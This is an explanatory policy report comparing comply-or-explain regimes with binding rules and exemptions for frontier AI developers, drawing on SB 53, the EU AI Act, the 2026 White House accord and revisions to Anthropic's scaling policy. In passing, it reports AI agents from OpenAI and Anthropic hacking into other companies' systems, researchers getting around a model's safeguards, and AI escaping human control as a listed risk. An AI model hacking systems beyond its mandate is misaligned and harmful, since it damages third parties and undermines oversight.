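# Comply or explain versus binding rules with exemptions in the regulation of frontier AI developers

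## How do comply-or-explain regimes differ from binding rules with exemptions?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Laws identify them mainly by how much computation they use for training. California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). It adds stricter duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list the severe risks that developers must assess under the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. Both lists include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

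Many of these companies also publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. Companies choose part of the content themselves. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework covers internal practices that go beyond current law.

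Under comply or explain, a company that wants to depart from a safety norm makes that decision itself and gives its reasons. Under a binding rule with exemptions, the company needs permission or must meet conditions set in advance. Both regimes allow for departures because any safety norm for frontier AI models will sometimes fit badly. The test it specifies may be out of date, a company may have a better one, or the only qualified tester may be busy.

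### Five arrangements

When a developer writes its own voluntary framework, it also decides when to depart from it. It can amend the text, and it may include an escape clause, which lets it set a commitment aside under stated conditions. Outsiders who object can complain or take their business elsewhere. The framework is no longer purely voluntary once a law penalizes violations of it. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

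Under a comply-or-explain regime, a firm must either follow a code that someone else wrote or state, publicly or to a regulator, why it did not. A firm that departs from the code breaks the rules only if it fails to give its reasons. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) maintains the best-known example, a code for the boards of companies listed in the UK. The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) requires companies to apply a set of broad Principles and lets them depart, with an explanation, only from the more detailed Provisions.

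Under a binding rule without exceptions, a firm breaks the law whenever it does not comply, whatever its reasons. Such rules are less common than they may sound. *Unrules* (Coglianese et al., 2021), a study of how US law lifts obligations as well as imposing them, cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's remark that rules with no exception for necessity or emergency are unfamiliar. It also reports a count of words across federal law, which found about one word that relieves an obligation for every five or six that impose one. Even when a rule's text has no exception, the regulator may decline to act on a breach. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*, a recommendation from the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, distinguishes this leniency from waivers and exemptions, which an agency gives in advance.

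Under a binding rule with exemptions, a firm must comply unless it is exempt. Either a regulator grants exemptions case by case, or the rule itself sets the conditions under which a firm need not comply. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case. According to its *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, it may grant a petition from someone who cannot meet a regulation if the exemption is in the public interest and provides an equivalent level of safety. A firm that does not comply and has no exemption is in breach, even if it has good reasons.

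Alternative means of compliance let a firm meet the purpose of a rule by a method other than the one the rule names. When an aircraft has an unsafe condition, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive that requires a particular fix. Under federal regulations, anyone may propose a different fix that provides an acceptable level of safety, but may use it only if the responsible FAA manager approves. A firm using an alternative means still has to fulfill the duty, whereas an exemption removes it. The difference is smaller in practice, because an FAA exemption must also provide equivalent safety.

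### Exemptions and scope exclusions

In everyday speech, "exempt" can refer to either a scope exclusion or an exemption. A scope exclusion keeps a class of firms, models or activities outside a rule altogether, while an exemption leaves a firm under the rule but releases it from a requirement in a stated case. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), a post about SB 53, credits the law with exempting smaller companies, but strictly this is a scope exclusion. A company with $400 million in revenue does not have to apply for relief from SB 53's stricter duties, prove anything about its models, or give reasons that others could examine.

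Coglianese et al. similarly distinguish carveouts, which lawmakers write into a rule for a whole category, from dispensations, which a regulator grants later to a particular party. These terms do not match exclusion and exemption exactly, because a rule can also contain a standing exemption with conditions that each firm must show it meets.

The difference matters for safety because nobody has to show that an excluded activity is harmless. In 2005 the US Congress excluded hydraulic fracturing fluids from obligations under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Coglianese et al. attribute this to lobbying by natural gas producers, not to any finding that the fluids were safe to drink.

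### The arrangements compared

The table gives the typical form of each arrangement. Real regimes mix them.

| | Self-written framework | Comply or explain | Binding rule without exceptions | Binding rule with exemptions | Alternative means of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the norm? | The developer | An outside body | Legislature or regulator | Legislature or regulator | Legislature or regulator |
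| Who decides on a departure? | The developer | The developer | Nobody can authorise one | The regulator, or the rule's authors through fixed conditions | The regulator, which approves or rejects the substitute method |
| Before or after the act? | The developer decides before; outsiders react after | The developer decides before; readers usually judge after | The regulator responds after a breach | Before, if the firm needs permission; after, if it applies fixed conditions itself | Usually before |
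| Who bears the burden of proof? | Critics, who must show a broken promise | The developer must give reasons but need not convince anyone first | The regulator, which must prove the breach | The developer, which must show that it qualifies | The developer, which must show that the substitute serves the purpose |
| Who sees the reasons? | Whomever the developer tells | The public, investors or a regulator | Perhaps a court or regulator, when setting a penalty | The regulator, and the public if it publishes them | The regulator, and the public if it publishes them |
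| What sanction follows? | Loss of trust, unless a law enforces the framework | Pressure from readers for a poor reason; a legal penalty for silence | A legal penalty for any departure | A legal penalty for departing without an exemption or outside its terms | A legal penalty for using an unapproved or inadequate substitute |

Delay hurts whichever side has the burden of proof. A developer that needs an exemption cannot lawfully release its model until the regulator grants one. Under comply or explain, the burden falls on objectors, and the model is usually out by the time they read the explanation. A code could require the explanation some weeks before release, which would warn objectors but not let them block the model. An understaffed regulator therefore slows developers down in an exemption regime but leaves them more or less alone under comply or explain.

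### Where comply or explain came from

Comply or explain began in British corporate governance. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Adrian Cadbury. The Cambridge Judge Business School traces its creation to a loss of investor confidence, made worse by the collapse of two companies, Coloroll and Polly Peck, whose published accounts had looked healthy. The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a code of practice for boards and recommended that every listed company registered in the UK state whether it complied and give reasons for any area where it did not. The committee thought this would work better than a statute, which would set a minimum standard and encourage boards to follow its letter rather than its spirit. Auditors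 would check whatever they could verify objectively, and the Stock Exchange could censure a company that failed to report. Investors, who elect the directors and can sell their shares, would judge whether a company's reasons were good, and no official would rule on them.

Those investors also had a motive to read explanations closely, because bad governance put their money at risk. A norm about biological weapons protects people who mostly own no shares in the developer and have no vote on its board. A comply-or-explain regime for frontier AI therefore needs other readers who have both the motive and the power to respond to a bad explanation.

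### Voluntary or mandatory, rigid or flexible

The Cadbury Committee called its code voluntary but expected the Stock Exchange to make the statement of compliance a condition of listing. It could do both because the code and the duty to explain are separate norms, and only the duty has to be binding. That duty is now in the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK listings. Under the FCA's *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* (2024), a listed company that has not followed every relevant provision all year must name the provisions, give the period of any continuing lapse and state its reasons. A company whose chair is also its chief executive departs from the code, but it breaks the law only if it fails to report this properly.

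Under the same rulebook, a company that stops meeting a particular binding requirement on controlling shareholders must describe the background and reasons in its annual report, but the FCA may still take action over the breach. A duty to explain therefore makes a regime comply or explain only if an honest explanation satisfies the firm's legal obligation.

Whether a norm is rigid or flexible is separate from whether it is mandatory, and depends on how much room it leaves a firm that intends to follow it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from high-level principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as a requirement to evaluate models under a set protocol. A statute that imposed only the principle would be mandatory but very flexible. A company's voluntary promise never to release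 a model without an outside test would be quite rigid.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that frontier AI regulation start with mandatory principles under close oversight, with more specific rules likely to follow. They assume that many safety practices are immature, and that regulators are better at assessing what a company does than at prescribing it in detail. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong.

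Habit can also make a flexible norm rigid in practice. In *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), the FRC complains that some stakeholders have turned its code into a compliance exercise from which companies feel they cannot depart.

### One missing test, five outcomes

Suppose a norm requires an outside evaluator to test, before release, whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. The EU's code of practice has a broader norm of this kind. A developer has finished a model, but its usual evaluator cannot start for a month and a rival has just launched. The developer's own staff have run their biology tests and found nothing alarming, and the company wants to release the model without the outside test.

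If the norm exists only in the developer's own framework, and no law enforces that framework, a few executives decide whether the company follows it. They can invoke an escape clause, amend the text or ignore it. The company also chooses what to disclose. It might publish a line in the model's documentation, or nothing, in which case the public won't find out until an employee talks. A journalist who suspects a broken promise has to find the evidence.

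Under comply or explain, the developer can still release the model when it likes, but it must disclose that it skipped the outside test and say why. A reasonable explanation might describe the evaluator's backlog, report what the internal tests covered and give a date for the outside test. If biosecurity researchers, customers or officials find the reasons weak, they can press the company to withdraw or restrict the model, but weak reasons do not make the release unlawful.

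Under a binding rule without exceptions, releasing the model without the required test is a violation, even if the evaluator has a backlog. The developer must wait a month or face the penalty. The drawback is that the rule still requires the test when it would be close to useless, for instance when the new model only corrects a small bug in one that passed last week.

Exemptions can let a developer release the bug fix without an outside test. The EU code fixes the condition for one exception in advance. Kodama and Chen note that signatories need no external evaluator for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". The developer with the impatient sales team could use such an exception only if its model met that definition, regardless of any backlog at the evaluator. If the regulator grants exemptions case by case, the developer applies and waits. Under a standard like the FAA's, it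 would have to show that releasing now is as safe as releasing after the outside test, and that an exemption serves the public. It could cite its internal results as evidence of safety, but not the rival's launch. The regulator might refuse, or might agree on condition that the model declines detailed biology questions until the evaluator has finished.

A developer that uses an alternative means of compliance must provide a substitute for the missing test. It might propose that a government laboratory do the testing, or that outside specialists observe the company's own team and examine the raw results. The regulator then decides whether the substitute serves the rule's purpose, which is to get an independent assessment of the model's dangers before its public release. Internal tests alone would probably not qualify, however thorough, because the developer's own employees run them.

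## Which kinds of regime apply to frontier AI developers now?

As of December 2026, no regime for frontier AI developers is comply or explain in the full British sense, where a company meets its legal duty by giving honest reasons for not complying. American developers work mainly under frameworks they write themselves. California can already fine a company for breaking its own framework, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union comes closest to the British model. A developer that has not signed the EU's code of practice must explain what it does instead, but the explanation must show that it complies with the law.

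The table applies the six questions from the earlier comparison to the arrangements now in use. Companies made the voluntary promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in September 2026. The pre-release review is a federal programme that gives US security agencies early access to new models.

| | Voluntary promises | Federal pre-release review | California, New York and Illinois laws | EU AI Act and code of practice |
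|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the norm? | Companies and governments agree on broad terms, and each company fills in the detail | The federal government, in an unpublished framework | The legislature lists topics, and the developer writes the commitments | The legislature sets the duties, and the code turns them into measures |
| Who decides on a departure? | The developer | The developer on paper, though officials have other powers to stop a release | The developer can amend its framework but cannot lawfully ignore it | The developer picks another method, and the Commission assesses it |
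| Before or after the act? | The developer decides before; outsiders react after | Before release | After a breach; Illinois auditors will look back once a year | The developer decides before; the Commission can ask questions throughout the model's life |
| Who bears the burden of proof? | Critics | Unclear, because the criteria are secret | The state, which must prove the breach | The developer |
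| Who sees the reasons? | Whomever the developer tells | Officials | Readers of published frameworks, model reports and, in Illinois, redacted audits | The EU's AI Office, and the public in some cases |
| What sanction follows? | Loss of trust, and perhaps action for deceiving the public | None on paper | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California | Fines linked to worldwide turnover |

### Voluntary promises

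Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and METR counts four more that joined later. Their strongest promise was to set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, and not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below them (THE Journal, *16 Companies Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems*, 2024). Taken alone, that is a rule without exceptions. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, so it could go ahead without admitting that it had departed from the rule.

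The signatories also agreed to publish their frameworks in time for a summit in France in February 2025. There were twenty signatories, but METR's survey lists twelve published policies, and companies faced no penalty for publishing late or not at all. Under the AI Seoul Summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), companies also agreed to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments, but each company could decide what was appropriate.

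On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord came after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control, under which each company is to have:

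1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking by the models themselves;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

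Unlike the Seoul commitments, which were about when a company would stop, the accord is mostly about how a company checks itself. An analysis in the National Law Review points out that the accord does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The accord also has no penalties, no supervising agency, no qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish their reports. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. A signatory that dropped its external auditor would not have to explain the decision to the public, though its board committee would presumably want an explanation.

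The promises might still gain some legal force. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports the argument that making them public could let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, punish companies that break them. It also asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", as the accord requires. An FTC case over weak controls would be much harder than one over a missing board committee, because the accord has no measure of their strength.

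Cato is more worried that officials have too much discretion. The accord does not limit the sanctions the government may use, and a company with a clean audit cannot be sure of avoiding them. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

### The federal pre-release review

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary programme for examining models before their release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to be "covered frontier models". Under the programme, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to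 choose those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the programme authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

On paper, then, a developer can decline the review without giving a reason, but Anthropic's experience that same month makes this freedom look less secure. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company cut off its Fable 5 model and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things. Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it suspended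 both models for everyone.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. In the letter lifting the controls, the commerce secretary said the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls had been "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

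The order's language on licensing was not an obstacle, because it limits only what the section on model review authorises, and a later section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. A developer deciding whether to skip the voluntary review must therefore also consider what the Commerce Department might do.

The review is hard to classify because its rules are secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August the White House called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to a meeting meant to end the confusion over frontier regulation. The government finalised the framework that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but did not release it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing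 system.

The present security review need not be so secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a review before release is reasonable in principle, and compares it with export controls. For decades, those controls have included public thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. A company could so work out its obligations without knowing how officials tested its product. Under the present review, a developer may not know whether it is departing from any requirement, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two developers alike.

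### State laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (quoted in Kodama and Chen). The law lists the topics the framework must cover, including the assessment of catastrophic risk, work with third parties and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). METR summarises the risks in scope as those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not set a limit on acceptable risk or specify which tests a company must run. The developer decides both, and the state can then hold it to those decisions.

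The developer that skips an outside biology test is in breach if its framework promised the test, and it risks a fine of up to $1 million, depending on the severity of the violation. If the framework never mentioned outside tests, the developer can skip them freely. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects to this feature of the state laws. Its proposal for federal legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, calls the laws necessary steps but notes that they do not guarantee adequate frameworks.

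The maximum fine is also small relative to these companies' revenue. SB 53's stricter duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine for a single violation is at most 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue. Several violations would cost more, and bad publicity might cost even more.

Such a law could even discourage precise promises, because the state can check a commitment to an outside test for every model more easily than a commitment to "appropriate" testing. SB 53 partly offsets this by requiring a large developer, in addition to its framework, to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part, so even a company with a vague framework must reveal roughly what it did. A developer can also be penalised for false or misleading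 statements about catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen describe legal protection for employees who report violations, which matters because outsiders may have no other way to learn that a company skipped a test.

A developer can also change its framework instead of breaking it. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. On this point Californian law does work like comply or explain, because the company decides and publishes its reason, and a poor reason does not make the change unlawful. The state can punish a developer for skipping a test it promised, but not if the developer first removed the promise from its framework and explained why.

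New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a more detailed framework than California's law does, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Neither difference changes who decides on a departure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law, SB 315, closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws.

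Illinois does add a new way to discover departures. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in US law. METR sets out how the audit works:

- The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on what it finds.
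- The developer must hand over the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but can insist on security measures such as reviews on its own premises.
- The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend corrections and assess the company's internal controls.
- Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted version on its website.

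The Illinois act defines the auditor's job, whereas the White House accord lets a company choose its auditor on any terms it likes. The public will also get an account of each serious departure from the rules by someone outside the company's staff, though this may arrive many months after the release and does not excuse the departure. The Illinois Attorney General enforces the act, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

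METR also stresses that these are audits of procedure. Auditors check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. They would report that a company had skipped a test only if it had committed to that test in its framework.

### The European Union's duty to explain

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws by setting duties that developers cannot write for themselves. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including by testing and securing the models and reporting serious incidents. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, can exempt a model above the computing threshold from these duties or apply them to a model below it.

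Article 55 of the Act gives developers three ways to show that they meet their duties. They can follow an approved code of practice, comply with a European harmonised standard (a technical standard drawn up for use with EU law), or "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission."

The code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, spells out the Act's general duties. Each signatory writes a safety and security framework, shares it with the AI Office and must then implement it. Even a company that follows the code in full has a good deal to explain, because before placing a model on the EU market it also sends the office a report justifying why the systemic risks are acceptable. It should engage independent evaluators for each new model, and at least every six months after that for its most capable ones. The code recommends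 giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release.

No developer has to sign the code. In a paragraph of its guidelines that Kodama and Chen reproduce, the Commission says that a developer that doesn't sign should explain how its own measures ensure compliance with the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the code. A company that used no outside evaluators would have to show this as a gap and say what it did instead. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, throughout each model's life, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply.

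This resembles the Cadbury Committee's design, but the legal effect is different. An honest explanation satisfies the British listing rule, while in the EU it is only evidence that the developer has met a binding duty. If the Commission finds the alternative inadequate, the developer has not complied with the Act, even if its gap analysis was candid.

The penalties are heavier too. Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the cap is $300 million, three hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

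So the EU regime is best described as alternative means of compliance, with a comply-or-explain code attached. It is looser in one respect than the aviation version, which requires approval before a firm uses its own method. Article 55 does not require prior approval, so a developer can release a model while the Commission is still assessing its alternative. The developer might use a poor substitute for an outside test for months before an official rejected it.

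The explanation also reaches far fewer people than one in a British annual report, because a non-signatory in the EU submits it to the AI Office. Even signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The office has powers that shareholders lack, such as the power to demand more information. But if it accepts a weak argument, outside biosecurity researchers will often be unable to notice, because they will not have seen the argument.

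Meta is the best-known company to have refused to sign the code. As METR notes, it must therefore demonstrate compliance by alternative adequate means. Even sound objections to the code would not be enough, because Meta would still need to show how it assesses and reduces the risks of its own models. The company did sign the White House accord, under which it faces no penalty and no supervising agency.

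Signatories have had to follow the code since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce the Act until 2 August 2026. How far a developer can depart from the code's measures depends on what the office will accept as adequate, and the office has had only four months to settle that.

### Proposals for binding federal standards

Three proposals in the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December 2026, when the publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The proposals differ in how much they leave to the developer before the government intervenes.

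Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most discretion. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer could run fewer tests than its rivals without breaking a federal standard. The government could still block the resulting model if it found the model dangerous.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing any advanced model. If a company's outside evaluator had a backlog, the company could not release the model just by publishing its reasons for skipping the test. It would have to wait or persuade the regulator that the model was fit for release without the test.

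The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn of a skipped test when it happened, whereas an Illinois auditor might find it a year later. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so courts would make some of the judgements after harm had occurred. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

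ARI's blueprint, from August 2026, keeps the company-written framework and adds the minimum standard that the state laws lack. It would cover developers that have begun or completed a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each framework would have to address five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
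- offensive cyber capability;
- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

For each area, the developer would propose its own methods of testing for the risk, explain why they are sufficient and state the threshold at which it will respond. A federal regulator would decide whether the framework was good enough.

Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework, much as an Illinois auditor will, and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. ARI would never delegate the second judgement to private firms. This second check would close the gap in the state laws, because a developer that promised no outside biology test could still fail if the federal standards required one.

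The regulator would update the standards periodically, drawing on industry practice and independent research. Better safety science could justify relaxing a technical requirement, but the public's margin of safety could never fall below that of the previous cycle. The regulator might therefore drop an outdated test at the next review. Until then, ARI offers developers no waiver, and explaining why they had not met the standard would not excuse them from it. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would halt further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute, so delay would hurt the developer.

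Such a system needs many skilled examiners. ARI thinks the government can maintain the expertise but probably can't keep up with the volume of work as developers and models multiply. ARI would let accredited private verifiers take over part of the compliance checks in areas where the regulator certifies that enough of them exist. Developers would choose some verifiers and the government would assign others, with fees passing through a fund that the regulator runs. ARI admits that a market for private verifiers may never emerge, and would keep government examiners in every area regardless. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

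Senior officials could respond to dangers that the standards fail to anticipate by ordering a developer to stop training or using a model, or to withdraw it from the market. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order. If the Fable 5 order had come under these rules, the government would have had to go to court within three days to keep it in force.

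## What have developers done with the exceptions they wrote for themselves?

In the best-documented departures from safety frameworks, no developer formally invoked an escape clause. Developers rewrote the commitment, read it narrowly or decided that it did not cover the model they wanted to release. Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026, when it dropped its implied promise to pause development if it could not keep its models' risks acceptably low. It also published far more of its reasoning than xAI or Google DeepMind when they loosened their frameworks.

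### METR's escape clause

In September 2023, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* proposed that a developer's safety framework should state which dangerous capabilities its current protections could handle. If the developer's models outgrew those protections, it would stop deploying or improving the models until the protections caught up. METR worried that cautious companies would stop while reckless ones carried on, so it suggested an escape clause.

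Under the clause, a developer could carry on only if it believed that the risks from other companies' progress were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including campaigning intensively for regulation. It would still have to test its models rigorously and work with governments on immediate limits for every developer, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

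This clause is a form of comply or explain in which the explanation would be very unpleasant to give. A chief executive who used it would have to tell staff and officials that the company was creating an immediate risk of catastrophe, which should deter anyone who merely wants to launch on time. But the company would judge for itself whether it met the conditions, and METR's list of people to inform did not include the public.

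### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of protections that became stricter as models became more capable. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the next set in place in time.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the exception to this rule widened. The 2023 version mentioned only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, so the exception now covered an ordinary competitor that spent less on safety.

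It was also easy to miss because Anthropic put it in a footnote. The opening of the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had meanwhile broken some of its smaller rules. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls that it found in October 2024:

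- It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced a placeholder test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- In one domain, it had not designed its tests to show the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. These explanations are good in that an outsider can disagree with them. But Anthropic also loosened two of the rules it had failed to follow. It extended the testing interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed tests, and dropped the fixed safety margin, saying nobody could yet calculate it with confidence.

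In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another commitment, to define the evaluations for the next safety level before it built models at the current one. Its reason was that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. When the company released Claude 4 Opus that May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not met requirements it had previously promised to meet. Obsolete later added a response from Anthropic and a clarification. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history, but the version history did not highlight it, and only a very diligent reader would have found it.

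### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It kept the company's existing protections but removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has five main parts in place of the old promise.

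Anthropic makes recommendations for the whole industry that it does not commit to following alone. One covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Developers of such models should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security that can stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic's own plan for such models is more modest. It will extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use, and send policymakers recommendations for detecting the threat early.

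Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will grade its progress in public and try not to lower goals just because it cannot reach them. By April it had met two of them, one of which was to launch research projects on unconventional forms of security.

Anthropic wrote its own comply-or-explain code, which requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its models, including some that it uses only internally. The report assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The company must keep to the protections it has described or report any noteworthy deviation.

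The rules are stricter if the company thinks AI is creating high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because others are doing so. It must then compare its risks and protections with those of its competitors, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve the report. These rules keep much of METR's confession and bring it to a larger audience, but the company no longer has to exhaust the alternatives first.

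Outside review is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable" and the published report leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their own findings on the report's reasoning and redactions. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks only whether the company followed its procedures.

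Finally, Anthropic keeps a conditional form of the pause in an appendix on competitors. It will delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained their risks and its own protections are weaker. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

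Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong protections and lower them if competitors did less, whereas it now promises weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and the weaker promise applies when it can't tell.

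### The case for the change

The fullest defence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the original idea, now works for Anthropic and led the rewrite. Karnofsky (2026) gives his own views, not the company's, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the old policy achieved something by requiring Anthropic to make its models hard to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden answers) on chemical and biological weapons. That took work from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts they would have done it without the policy.

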